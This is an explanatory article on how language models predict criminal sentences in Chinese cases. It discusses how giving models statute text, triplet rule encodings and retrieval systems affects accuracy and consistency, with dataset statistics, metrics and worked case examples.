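# Giving language models statutes and explicit reasoning steps before they draft criminal sentences

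## What is the sentencing task, and what does consistency mean in it?

Judgment prediction means inferring from the facts of a criminal case which articles of law apply, what the charge is and what sentence follows. Researchers tried to predict court decisions with statistics as early as the 1950s. More recently they have used large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can draft a whole judgment. These models get the prison term wrong more often than any other part.

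Researchers have tried two aids, statute injection and reasoning chains. Statute injection means putting the text of legal provisions, or an encoding of it, into the model's input. A reasoning chain is a series of written steps from the facts to the sentence, which the model is instructed or trained to produce. Nearly all the experiments use Chinese criminal cases, and most use models far weaker than the best of late 2026. Whether either aid helps also depends on what counts as a good sentence, since a draft can be close to the court's term but illegal, or legal but arbitrary.

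### From the facts to the term

Chinese judges decide a criminal case in steps, and *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models on 20 Chinese legal tasks, divides judgment prediction along the same lines. The judge first settles the facts: who took what, from whom, and how. The judge then identifies the articles of the Criminal Law that the conduct breaches and, from those, the charge, which is the formal name of the offence (such as theft, fraud or robbery). The article also sets a sentencing range, the minimum and maximum punishment for an offence of a given seriousness. The judge chooses a term within that range and raises or lowers it for sentencing factors such as the amount stolen, a confession or a previous conviction.

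The applicable articles constrain the charge, and both constrain the prison term. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, built a model that links articles, charge and term in a graph with no loops. It beat models without the links on every part of the task. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, tested the effect of removing such links. In their system, a small trained classifier proposes candidate answers, and a language model picks among them after reading similar past cases. The system normally passes the predicted article to the charge step, and both to the term step. Without those links, accuracy on charges in 1,698 test cases fell from 94.18% to 85.58%, and accuracy on prison terms, sorted into ten bands, fell from 43.52% to 39.53%.

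Even with the links in place, the system got the term right less than half the time, though it got the charge right more than nine times in ten. This gap appears throughout the field. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), a report on a competition that drew 601 teams, attributes it to the many factors that affect a term, from the defendant's age to the sum of money involved. Some of these factors also require judgment, as *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. To decide whether a theft was pickpocketing, for example, a court has to consider whether it happened in a public place and whether the victim was carrying the property.

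Chinese cases dominate this research partly because China has a civil law system, in which judges must ground their decisions in written articles, so there is a definite text to give the model. In common law countries, much more of the law comes from earlier decisions. The other reason is that the Supreme People's Court publishes many judgments on a website, China Judgments Online, and courts write them in a standard format. For *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) gathered 5,730,302 criminal documents from the site and extracted the articles, charges and terms with simple text-matching patterns, so nobody had to label them by hand. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists another Chinese collection, CAIL-Long, with 1,129,053 criminal cases and about as many civil ones.

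### Statute, interpretation and guideline

The statute alone often does not settle which sentencing range applies. Article 266 of the Criminal Law, on fraud, sets three ranges according to the amount involved, but does not define the amounts in figures. A "large" amount brings up to three years' imprisonment or a lighter measure, a "huge" amount three to ten years, and an "especially huge" amount ten years or more, or life. Serious circumstances can also move a case into the upper two ranges.

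Judicial interpretations, in which the highest judicial bodies lay down how courts should apply a statute, supply some of the figures. In December 2016, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued a joint opinion that does the same for phone and internet fraud. According to a Chinese news report, *三部门:电信网络诈骗价值3000元以上可判刑* (张 and 阚, 2016), the opinion sets "large" at RMB 3,000, "huge" at RMB 30,000 and "especially huge" at RMB 500,000. It also lets courts add up repeated, unpunished frauds from the past two years. Caixin's English-language report, *Supreme People's Court Clamps Down on Phone Scammers* (2016), describes the rules as legally binding.

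Sentencing guidelines are official rules, often regional, that set thresholds and adjustments within the statutory range, such as what sum counts as "huge" in a province or how far a confession may lower the term. Chen and colleagues collected 200 guidelines from provinces and municipalities for their experiments, alongside 51,784 statutes. Where a threshold is regional, the same sum can fall into different sentencing ranges in two provinces, even when both courts follow their rules.

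Even with statute injection, a model cannot tell from the full text of Article 266 whether RMB 50,000 counts as "large" or "huge".

### A fraud in Hunan

Chen and colleagues' running example is a case that depends on that sum. In September 2021 a man named Deng, who needed money urgently, pretended to own more than a thousand tons of timber in Hunan Province and offered it for sale. He asked for a deposit of RMB 50,000, which the victim, Shi, paid through an intermediary on 19 September. Police arrested Deng on 21 December. He confessed truthfully, repaid the loss and obtained Shi's forgiveness.

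The judge's reasoning follows the stages above. Deng had obtained money by inventing facts, which is fraud, so Article 266 applied. The statute sets a sentence of up to three years for a large amount and three to ten years for a huge one. The judge chose between them using the implementing rules of the Hunan High People's Court, which treat RMB 50,000 as huge, so the three-to-ten-year range applied. The 2016 opinion did not apply because it covers only phone and internet fraud. The confession and the forgiveness allowed a lighter sentence, and the court gave Deng three years, the bottom of the range.

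Faulty reasoning can also produce a three-year sentence, though, because three years is the top of the range below. A draft that wrongly treated RMB 50,000 as merely "large", ignored the confession and imposed the maximum would reach the same 36 months, and a comparison of the numbers alone would score it as perfect. Two of the systems in Chen and colleagues' comparison made the opposite error, which is easier to spot, by proposing one to two years.

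### The datasets and their gaps

Most experiments draw on four collections of cases, and each leaves a lot out.

CAIL2018 is the largest of these datasets, with 2,676,075 cases covering 183 articles and 202 charges. Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant, since several defendants would make the task much harder. They dropped charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, including the charges of insulting the national flag and jailbreak. They also removed the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law because these do not relate to specific charges. Removing them is reasonable for predicting charges but less so for sentencing, because they contain the general rules on repeat offenders, voluntary surrender and mitigation. The ten most common charges make up 79.0% of the remaining cases, and the ten rarest make up 0.12%.

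Experiments with language models usually use a narrower range of cases. Chen and colleagues, following the protocol of Wu and colleagues, removed every case that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term, and then every case with more than one charge or more than one applicable article. They sampled 82,138 of the remaining cases. Fei and colleagues also removed death and life sentences before drawing their 500 test cases.

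CJO22, also from Wu and colleagues, holds 1,698 later cases from the same website and is used only for testing. They used later cases to avoid leakage, since a model trained on a judgment can reproduce its sentence without working it out. The OpenAI models in their study were trained on text up to September 2021, so newer cases were not in their training data. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3, a model family from 2025, on CJO22, and for models that recent the dates alone no longer rule out leakage. The two papers also describe the dataset differently (164 articles in one, 66 in the other), which is a reason to be careful about comparing their scores.

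The LAIC-2021 dataset, from a Chinese legal AI competition, includes the court's written reasoning as well as the outcome, so it can test whole draft opinions. *LegalChainReasoner* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only the crimes from it with more than 500 cases, which left 12 crimes, with 33,841 cases for training and 1,200 for testing. The study also tested models on 100 cases involving the same 12 crimes from the People's Court Case Database, which the Supreme People's Court runs as a reference for lower courts. These cases are more complex and more of them come from appeals, and every model in the study did worse on them.

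The filters often remove the cases that make sentencing hard. A defendant who has committed several crimes gets a term for each charge and then a total. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019) predicts the term for each charge separately, using a purpose-built dataset of more than 200,000 cases, but this problem can't be studied with a dataset of single-charge cases. Life and death sentences are missing because they have no length in months. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021) keeps them by counting life as 350 months and death as 400, both above the longest fixed term, which is 15 years, or 25 for several crimes. On that scale, the difference between life imprisonment and execution is smaller than the difference between five years and ten. Dropping such cases is probably more honest, but it means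 that most published results apply to cases with one defendant, one fairly common charge and a fixed term.

### Measuring the error

Some metrics treat the sentence as a number of months. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual terms. Root mean square error squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one very large miss counts for more than several small ones.

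Others sort terms into bands, such as up to 6 months, 6 to 9 months, and so on up to over 10 years. Interval accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted term falls in the same band as the actual one. For each band, precision is the share of the cases the model put there that belong there, and recall is the share of the band's true cases that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the bands, so a rare band counts as much as a common one. The same calculation works for charges, where equal weighting can greatly change the score. One of the simple neural networks that Xiao and colleagues tested on CAIL2018 learned the common charges but missed most of the rare ones, so it reached 97.6% accuracy on charges with an average recall of only 21.4%.

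Band boundaries are arbitrary, and differences within a band disappear. Shi and colleagues give these as their reasons for avoiding bands.

Log-distance is |log(*t* + 1) − log(*p* + 1)|, where *t* is the actual term and *p* the predicted term, both in months. A six-month error therefore counts for more on a short sentence than on a long one. The CAIL2018 competition converted the distance into points, giving 1.0 for a distance up to 0.2, 0.8 for one up to 0.4, and so on down to zero for anything above 1. Fei and colleagues use a version rescaled so that higher is better.

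Which model is best can depend on which of these metrics is used. In an invented example, two models, A and B, are tested on two cases in which the court gave 6 months and 108 months. The example uses natural logarithms, and the relevant bands are "up to 6 months" and "7 to 10 years".

| | Prediction for the 6-month case | Prediction for the 108-month case | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Interval accuracy | Competition points (average) |
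|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 90 | 9 months | 12.7 months | 100% | 1.0 |
| Model B | 14 | 100 | 8 months | 8 months | 50% | 0.7 |

Model B does better on the measure that counts months. Model A does better on the other two measures because model B more than doubled a sentence that should have been six months.

In real results, too, the ranking can depend on the metric. On CJO22, Chen and colleagues report that RoBERTa, a general-purpose text classifier, has higher interval accuracy than LADAN, a model that specialises in telling similar articles apart (35.34% against 33.69%), but lower macro-F1 (19.27 against 24.55). On the 100 reference cases, Shi and colleagues gave their largest model either plain statute text or a structured version of it. The structured version had a lower mean absolute error (29.65 months against 29.94) but a higher root mean square error (45.36 against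 43.77). A claim that a method "improves sentencing" is therefore incomplete without the metric.

### Four senses of consistency

These metrics all compare a draft with what one court did in one case. Consistency is a different property, and the word has at least four meanings in this field.

Run-to-run consistency is whether a model gives the same criminal sentence each time it is given the same case. The results may differ because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Fei and colleagues, for instance, ran GPT-4 at its default randomness setting of 0.7, while a setting of zero would have made its output close to deterministic.

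Like-case consistency means that cases alike in every legally relevant way receive similar sentences. This is usually what people have in mind when they complain that courts are inconsistent. Yifan Wu's *Reducing Judicial Inconsistency through AI* (2025) gives the example of two electric bicycle thefts in different regions. The thief who stole a bicycle worth RMB 1,860 got five months and a fine of RMB 2,000, while the thief who stole one worth RMB 2,071 got six months and a fine of RMB 4,000. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because the second bicycle was worth more and the terms differ by only a month. But it shows that someone has to decide which differences are legally relevant before anyone can call two cases alike. In this example, the relevance of region is the hardest to judge. Wu's review of earlier research reports that where a case is heard affects the outcome more than the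 defendant's gender does, and some of that effect may come from regional guidelines that courts are right to follow.

Internal consistency means that the sentence fits the reasoning and the articles cited in the same draft. Statutory compliance means that the sentence is within the range the law allows. A robbery case from Shi and colleagues shows the difference. Masked men with knives and pickaxe handles robbed two petrol stations of a little over RMB 1,300 in total, and the court gave the defendant 42 months. Robbery at this level carries three to ten years under Article 263. BART, an older text-generation model, correctly described a robbery but proposed 30 months, which is below the legal minimum. AttS2S, another older model, got the defendant's name wrong, called the crime fraud and proposed 36 months. That sentence is lawful for the robbery, but it does not fit the draft's own reasoning.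 The researchers' own system described the robbery correctly and proposed 48 months, which was six months from the court's sentence, the same error as AttS2S.

A draft can also fail in the opposite way, by reasoning consistently from a wrong premise. In Deng's case, a model could classify RMB 50,000 as a "large" amount, cite the range of up to three years, and choose two years because he confessed. Each step follows from the one before, but the sentence is a year below the minimum because the amount counts as "huge" in Hunan.

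Treating like cases alike doesn't guarantee appropriate sentences either. A program that gave everyone convicted of fraud twelve months would have perfect run-to-run consistency, and perfect like-case consistency too, because any two similar frauds would get the same term. But it would give Deng two years less than the legal minimum, and it would give someone who stole millions the same term as him. The definition of like-case consistency allows this because it only covers like cases. Conversely, a program that picked a random term between three and ten years for every "huge" fraud would always comply with Article 266, but two identical defendants could get sentences seven years apart.

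## How is the right statute found, and does its text alone improve the sentence?

A draft can comply with the law only if it starts from the right provision, which in Deng's case is Article 266 in the version in force at the time. A model can recall the text from its training or receive it in its input. The second option requires finding the article first.

### Recalling the law from memory

In one LawBench task, a model must recite an article of law given its number. Fei and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 100 with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-4 scored 15.38. It invented provisions or answered that existing laws did not exist. Qwen-1.5-72B, a general-purpose Chinese model, scored 29.13. The best of the 21 models, a small Chinese model called Wisdom-Interrogatory that was further trained on laws and regulations,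 scored only 43.05.

Those models came out between 2022 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. A newer and stricter test gave better results, though still not good ones. For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split all 306 Chinese national statutes, in 424 versions, into 64,849 entries, down to paragraphs and subparagraphs. They gave ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text of a provision and the version of the law it came from, and asked for the provision's number. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models got about 56%, the next model got 24.1%, and the other six did worse. In the reverse task, writing out a provision from its number, Doubao was again the best but still got roughly one character in eleven wrong.

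A reader could easily miss these errors. When asked for Article 45 of the Advertising Law, DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct text, then continued without a break into penalties from Article 64. When asked for Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which deals with permanent residents, it produced a provision about people stranded by natural disasters and equipment failure that appears in no version of that law. In other answers it gave the wording of an older version of the law.

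Outdated versions are a particular problem because legislators often renumber articles when they amend a law, and web search doesn't necessarily fix this. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with search on, for Article 82 of the Securities Law as of 31 August 2014. The right answer was a one-line ban on using public funds to trade securities. The model instead returned a long provision on company takeovers, which was Article 82 in 1998 but became Article 89 in 2005. Its reasoning trace included the web page's 1998 date, but the model used the page anyway. Doubao made a similar mistake with the Administrative Litigation Law. Two examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that a search can return official text that was no longer in force on the date in question.

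Sentencing may be an easier case than these results suggest. *CLAW* covers laws on subjects from patents to the ecology of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau. A criminal sentence rests mostly on one law, whose articles on theft and fraud must appear in training data far more often than an article on permanent residents. Models may still need to know the law even when a system looks it up. In the first version of LawBench, Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that no search method reliably finds every provision a hard case needs, and that a model without the basic concepts can't connect the provisions it does receive.

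However, a model that knows the text may not use it well. *CLAW* also asked the ten models to analyse the central dispute in 254 cases that the Supreme People's Court had published as guidance. Doubao, the best at recalling articles, ranked seventh for its analysis. Models with better recall did tend to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.61), but with only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

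### Choosing the article

Keyword search is the oldest way to find an article. It ranks articles by the words they share with the facts, usually giving more weight to rare words. But facts and statutes use different vocabularies. The account of Deng's crime is about timber, a deposit and an intermediary, and Article 266 contains none of those words.

Vector search can match texts that are worded differently. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system returns the articles whose vectors are closest to that of the facts. But an article can be about the same subject as a case without applying to it. For example, taking a phone from a bag and taking it at knifepoint sound similar but fall under different articles. Xu and colleagues blame this reliance on surface similarity for much of the weakness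 of current statute search.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of past cases, each labelled with the articles that the court applied, and gives every article a probability of applying to the new case. It doesn't use the text of the statute. Because it depends on past cases, it performs poorly on rare offences and cannot predict an article that legislators added after its training data ended.

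Language models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can follow an unusual set of facts but have trouble picking the right article number out of hundreds. On LawBench's version of this task, where the prompt also names the charge, Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the articles for theft and robbery well but missed those for less common crimes such as illegal logging.

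Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration*, combined the two in a system called Uni-LAP, which resembles the classifier-and-model system of Wu and colleagues but needs no collection of similar cases. It works as follows:

1. The classifier proposes the three most probable articles. Its training includes an extra penalty for leaving a correct article out of the top three, since at this stage a wrong candidate does less harm than a missing one.
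2. A language model breaks each candidate into its conditions, finds the matching parts of the facts, and decides whether the article fits.
3. The language model then chooses the most relevant of the articles that fit. If none does, it may look beyond the three candidates.

The last step is needed because several articles can fit the same conduct. Someone who breaks into a house and wrecks it has both intruded and damaged property. If the damage is the main point of the case, the article on property damage should apply.

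On cases from CAIL2018, the results were:

| System | Accuracy on articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.40% |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.98% |
| Simple neural network alone | 68.49% |
| CrimeBERT (a classifier pre-trained on criminal cases) alone | 74.99% |
| CrimeBERT with GPT-3.5 | 82.50% |
| Simple neural network with GPT-4o | 85.68% |
| CrimeBERT with GPT-4o | 87.56% |

Combining the classifier with a language model works much better than using either alone. It also makes the classifier's quality matter much less, since CrimeBERT's 6.5-point lead over the simple network shrinks to under two points once GPT-4o makes the final choice. GPT-3.5, which did very poorly on its own, does well when it only has to choose among three candidates.

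Most of the language model's contribution comes from that final choice. When Chi and colleagues removed it and kept every article that fit, accuracy fell to 59.45%, barely above GPT-4o alone. Accuracy fell much less, to 86.21%, when they removed the detailed matching of conditions. So GPT-4o could identify relevant articles, but it also included too many that weren't relevant.

The Uni-LAP figures cover only articles that appeared more than 1,000 times. Chi and colleagues kept 73 such articles of the 183 in the full dataset, so the system had plenty of past cases for each one it had to recognise. Its accuracy could be much lower on rare offences, where a judge might actually want help finding the law.

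### The right article and the wrong paragraph

An article often contains more than one sentencing range. For example, Article 257 of the Criminal Law covers using violence to interfere with someone's freedom to marry. Its first paragraph allows up to two years' imprisonment or short-term detention, and its second sets two to seven years if the victim dies. A system that retrieves Article 257 has found the right law in both situations, but it must still determine which range applies.

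Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, measured how much harder it is to identify the right paragraph of a statute than the right article. They built a dataset of 20,004 cases covering 20 articles and 47 paragraphs, and had law PhD students check the labels. DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 score of 84.4 on articles and 45.4 on paragraphs. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.6 and 45.2, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 67.8 and 18.2.

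The articles in the dataset have 2.35 paragraphs on average, so a system that found the right article 84% of the time and then picked a paragraph at random would be right in about 36% of cases. The comparison is only a loose one because F1 isn't the percentage of correct answers, but DeepSeek-V3 doesn't seem to have done far better than guessing.

Adding retrieved legal text to the input hardly helped. With it, DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.0 on paragraphs, o1 scored 47.8, and Qwen2.5-14B fell to 14.7. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped more, raising DeepSeek-V3 to 53.7 and o1 to 51.6.

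The text of a statute may not be enough to identify the right provision. In one case, a man who had been drinking drove through a police checkpoint, hit two vehicles and injured an officer. Article 277 punishes obstructing officials in its first paragraph and violently attacking police officers in its fifth, and both describe what he did. The fifth fits better because the victim was a police officer, and a model has to identify that detail as decisive. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model write a question that distinguishes each pair of similar paragraphs, such as whether the victim was a police officer, and then answer it from the facts. This improved precision by 8.26% and recall by 5.83% over earlier methods.

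Even the right paragraph doesn't always fix the range, since Article 266 puts all three of its ranges for fraud in a single paragraph.

### Giving the model the text

LawBench directly tests whether giving a model the correct statutory article improves the criminal sentence it proposes. The article comes from the court's own judgment, so no retrieval system could find a better one.

Fei and colleagues ran 500 cases from CAIL2018 in two versions. In the first, the prompt contained the facts, the charge and the number of the article. The second added the article's full text at the end. They ran each version with and without a worked example. The models had to give a prison term in months, and the score was the rescaled log-distance, where higher is better. The table shows the eight models in their main results, which they chose because each was the best at one or more of LawBench's 20 tasks.

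| Model | No example, number only | No example, with text | One example, number only | One example, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.62 | 81.91 | 83.21 | 82.74 |
| InternLM2-20B | 81.81 | 83.19 | 81.57 | 82.04 |
| InternLM2-7B | 81.42 | 80.11 | 80.11 | 80.21 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 81.32 | 79.95 | 80.77 | 79.11 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 80.36 | 81.10 | 81.16 | 81.57 |
| LexiLaw | 78.08 | 74.92 | 73.66 | 70.93 |
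| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.23 | 75.52 | 78.95 | 79.00 |
| StableBeluga2-70B | 76.06 | 65.35 | 75.80 | 63.59 |

Without an example, six of the eight models did worse when they had the statute text. Only InternLM2-20B and Wisdom-Interrogatory did better. Across all 21 models in the study, 14 did worse and seven did better. Fei and colleagues had seen this pattern in the 2023 version, where they concluded that most language models cannot use article content effectively and that simple retrieval may not improve results further.

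The second half of that conclusion holds up better than the first. If the text made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would still occur about one time in five. With one worked example in the prompt, scores rose for four of the eight main models and fell for the other four. Most of the changes are also small compared with the effect of settings that have nothing to do with law. ChatGPT's score fell by 1.91 points when it got the text, but its score without the text rose by 2.79 points when Fei and colleagues turned its randomness down to zero.

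GPT-4's results are the best evidence for a real loss. It did worse with the statute text in all four comparisons, with and without an example and at both randomness settings, but only by 0.47 to 1.11 points. StableBeluga2 is the only model in the table with a drop too large to attribute to noise, at more than ten points both times.

The statute's text did not reliably improve the sentences, and in a few models it made them worse. There are several possible reasons, and they don't all explain the same result.

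#### The range is too wide

LawBench's sample case for the version that includes the statute's text involves a man named Sun, who climbed into a fellow villager's yard, smashed the villager's belongings and later punched him. Sun was charged with illegal intrusion into a residence, for which Article 245 allows up to three years' imprisonment or short-term detention, and the court gave him four months. Article 245 rules out 40 months, but a model that proposed 30 months would be within the law and still 26 months above the court's sentence. Guidelines and past sentences would bring the model closer because they show where in the range sentences usually fall.

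This is probably the main reason the text didn't help more. It can't explain why scores went down, unless the figures in the article shift the model's answer towards them. A model that has just read "three years" might be less likely to answer "four months". That seems plausible, but LawBench doesn't test it.

#### The model already had the number

According to the task description, both versions of the prompt named the charge and the article. However, the sample prompt that Fei and colleagues print for the version without the article's text shows only the charge, so the two versions may have differed by slightly more than the text. A model that already knows what "Article 245" or "illegal intrusion" stands for would learn little from reading the article's text.

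This explanation is incomplete, because the models that know the law worst don't gain the most from seeing its text. The two models that improved in the first comparison, Wisdom-Interrogatory and InternLM2-20B, were respectively the best and the worst of the eight at reciting articles. GPT-4 recited badly but had the highest score without the text. Reciting may be the wrong test, because someone can know that intrusion usually brings a few months in prison without being able to quote Article 245, and that rough knowledge is more useful for this task.

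#### The software cut the text off

Fei and colleagues limited inputs to 2,048 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads) and cut the end off anything longer. The article came last, so it would be cut first. Their appendix shows that this potentially serious flaw affected few cases. Without a worked example, 14 of the 500 inputs exceeded the limit in the version without the article's text, and 30 did in the version with it.

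The cut is also unlikely to explain a loss, because it made the two versions of all 30 cases more alike, which should shrink any difference between them. Fourteen inputs were already too long and were cut at the same point in both versions, so the model should have received the same input twice. In the other 16, the facts and the charge fitted, and the cut removed only part of the article.

The appendix counts characters, but the limit is in tokens, and Llama-based models such as StableBeluga2 often use more than one token for a Chinese character. The cut therefore probably affected many more of StableBeluga2's inputs than the character counts suggest. Prompts for chat models also normally end with a marker for where the answer should start. If the cut removed that marker too, a model might have continued the statute instead of giving a sentence. This is a guess, but it could explain part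 of StableBeluga2's drop.

#### Longer prompts confuse weaker models

Fei and colleagues report that ChatLaw-33B, a model for legal use, often produced irrelevant responses when it had the article text, and its score fell from 67.00 to 53.63. A model that gives no usable answer scores badly however well it might have judged the case, so the drop shows a failure to follow instructions and is weak evidence about whether statutes help with sentencing.

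The statute's text can also distract a model that does answer. Article 245 covers intrusion, but it also covers illegal searches and abuse of power by judicial personnel, which had nothing to do with Sun. Xu and colleagues list such distraction among the main weaknesses of language models in legal analysis. This explanation best fits a small but steady loss like GPT-4's.

Both problems should be smaller in newer models, and the drops may well have disappeared by now. The most recent models in LawBench date from April 2024, and models have since become far better at following instructions and handling long inputs. But the range will still be wide, because a better model doesn't make Article 245 more specific.

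#### The score measures the wrong thing

Log-distance only compares the model's term with the court's. The most obvious reason to give a model the statute is to keep its sentence within the legal range, but LawBench doesn't report how many sentences were legal in either version. For example, the law might require at least three years for a robbery for which the court gave 42 months. If a model moves from 34 months to 54 after reading the article, its sentence becomes legal but its score gets worse. The paired test therefore shows that the text didn't bring sentences closer to the courts' own, but it doesn't show whether the text made more of them legal.

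It also covers only models not specifically trained to work this way. Fine-tuning a model with statutes in its input might teach it how to use them.

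## Does it help to break a statute into conditions and consequences?

Shi and colleagues trained models with statutes in their input and compared two ways of supplying the law. One gave the model the plain text of the relevant articles. The other gave it the same law as short rules, each linking conditions to a punishment, which a small additional network converted into vectors. They call this second system LegalChainReasoner, and it came closer to the courts' sentences than models given the plain text. But the plain text usually helped too, and for the largest model it accounted for most of the improvement.

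### Splitting a provision

Each rule is a triplet. The premise describes what the defendant did, the situation describes the result or how serious it was, and the conclusion gives the punishment. The format comes from legal norm theory, which treats a provision as a set of such rules. A judge applies only the branch of a long article that fits the case, and the triplets list those branches separately.

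Robbery is a good example because its article has so many branches. Article 263, in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), sets three to ten years and a fine for taking property by violence, coercion or any other method. It then lists eight aggravating circumstances, any of which raises the punishment to at least ten years. Written as triplets, part of the article would look roughly like this:

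| Premise | Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Takes property by violence OR coercion OR another method | No aggravating circumstance | 3 to 10 years, and a fine |
| Takes property in the same way | Someone is seriously injured OR dies | 10 years or more, life or death, and a fine or confiscation |
| Robs a bank OR another financial institution | No further condition | 10 years or more, life or death, and a fine or confiscation |
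| Robs with a gun | No further condition | 10 years or more, life or death, and a fine or confiscation |

A language model does the splitting. In an earlier version of the paper, Shi and colleagues list the five rules in its prompt:

- Every behaviour and condition in the provision must appear in some triplet.
- Behaviour belongs in the premise, and the resulting state of affairs in the situation.
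- AND and OR must be explicit wherever conditions combine.
- The model must replace pronouns and indirect references with what they refer to.
- The conclusion must give the sentencing range as the law sets it.

These rules target mistakes that the model made while the researchers were developing the prompt, such as leaving out behaviours, misplacing an AND or OR, and misreading a range. The rule on references could be useful on its own. Article 267, for instance, punishes armed snatching "in accordance with" Article 263, so a model that receives only Article 267 isn't given a sentencing range.

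Legal experts judged 98% of the resulting triplets correct across the 12 crimes in the study. Open-ended phrases such as "etc." and "other" are the most likely to cause errors. If the model drops one of these phrases, some cases have no matching rule, and if it attaches the phrase to the wrong condition, the rule misstates the law. Shi and colleagues had people check and correct every triplet before use, so their experiments test correct triplets, not the raw extraction output. Checking every triplet is reasonable in practice too, because each crime has only a few articles and the same triplets can be reused for every case.

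Splitting an article into parts doesn't supply legal rules that the article lacks. A triplet for fraud still contains the words "huge amount", and a model would still need the Hunan rules to determine that Deng's RMB 50,000 qualifies.

### From triplets to vectors

A language model first looks up a vector for each token in its input. LegalChainReasoner's encoder, the additional network, starts from the same vectors and condenses each triplet into one vector. In the formulas below, every *W* and *b* stands for numbers the encoder learns in training.

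1. The encoder averages the token vectors within each part of the triplet. For a part *x* with |*x*| tokens, this gives *e*ₓ = (1/|*x*|) Σ *E*(*t*), where *E*(*t*) is the vector of token *t*. The triplet is now three vectors.
2. An attention step updates each of the three vectors with a weighted mix of all three, so the vector for the premise can reflect the punishment attached to it. The encoder adds the result to the original vectors and pools the three into a single vector, *r*.
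3. A general transformation, the same for all crimes, produces *G* = *W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*r* + *b*₁) + *b*₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. A charge-specific transformation produces *C* = *W*꜀*G* + *b*꜀. Each of the 12 charges has its own *W*꜀ and *b*꜀.
5. A gate decides how much of each version to keep. It computes *g* = σ(*W*ᵍ*G* + *b*ᵍ), where σ squeezes every number to between 0 and 1, and then *t* = *g* ⊙ *C* + (1 − *g*) ⊙ *G*, where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.
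6. A last layer combines *r* and *t* into the final vector. The system places the final vectors of all the charge's triplets in front of the token vectors for the facts, and the language model then writes the opinion, including the prison term.

Averaging discards word order, so "at least 3 and at most 10 years" has the same average as "at least 10 and at most 3 years". Reordering the words of a condition that mixes AND with OR also leaves the average unchanged, so much of the logic that the extraction prompt preserves is lost in step 1. Shi and colleagues tried three other ways of pooling the tokens, but these don't keep the order either, and averaging gave the lowest error.

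The encoder receives only the triplets and the charge, not the facts of the case, so after training it produces the same vectors for every robbery. The language model must therefore do any matching of branches to cases.

### Errors with and without the law

The main experiment used the 12 crimes from LAIC-2021, with the charge given. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The models learned to reproduce the court's opinion, and the part stating the sentence counted twice in the training objective. The researchers then tested them on 1,200 cases from the same dataset and, without further training, on the 100 harder reference cases. These are the mean absolute errors in months:

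| Model | LAIC-2021: no law | LAIC-2021: plain text | LAIC-2021: triplets | Harder cases: no law | Harder cases: plain text | Harder cases: triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.29 | 18.88 | 15.41 | 38.85 | 26.53 | 24.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.57 | 18.11 | 15.61 | 49.32 | 36.92 | 32.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.47 | 18.01 | 15.74 | 40.71 | 37.08 | 33.43 |
| Lawyer-Llama-13B-V2 | 16.98 | 14.73 | 13.54 | 30.57 | 27.51 | 24.96 |
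| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.75 | 14.20 | 13.85 | 34.44 | 29.94 | 29.65 |

The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. "Triplets" means the full system, with the encoder. NeurJudge, the best of six older models that predict only the term, had an error of 17.37 months on LAIC-2021, about the same as that of the smallest language model when given no law.

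In Shi and colleagues' experiments, adding the plain text of the statute reduced the error for four of the five models on LAIC-2021 and for all five on the harder cases. The exception was Llama, whose error on LAIC-2021 rose from 17.29 to 18.88 months. Shi and colleagues emphasise this result and take it as a sign that merely exposing a model to legal text is insufficient. But Llama's error fell by more than 12 months on the harder cases and barely changed on two other samples, rising from 14.42 to 14.52 months on one and from 17.63 to 18.00 on the other. So it isn't clear that the text harms Llama in general.

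These results are much better for plain statute text than those of LawBench's paired test, where most models did slightly worse with it. Training could plausibly explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues' models could learn from thousands of examples how an article relates to a sentence. But the cases, models and metrics also differ, so the comparison can't show whether training is the reason.

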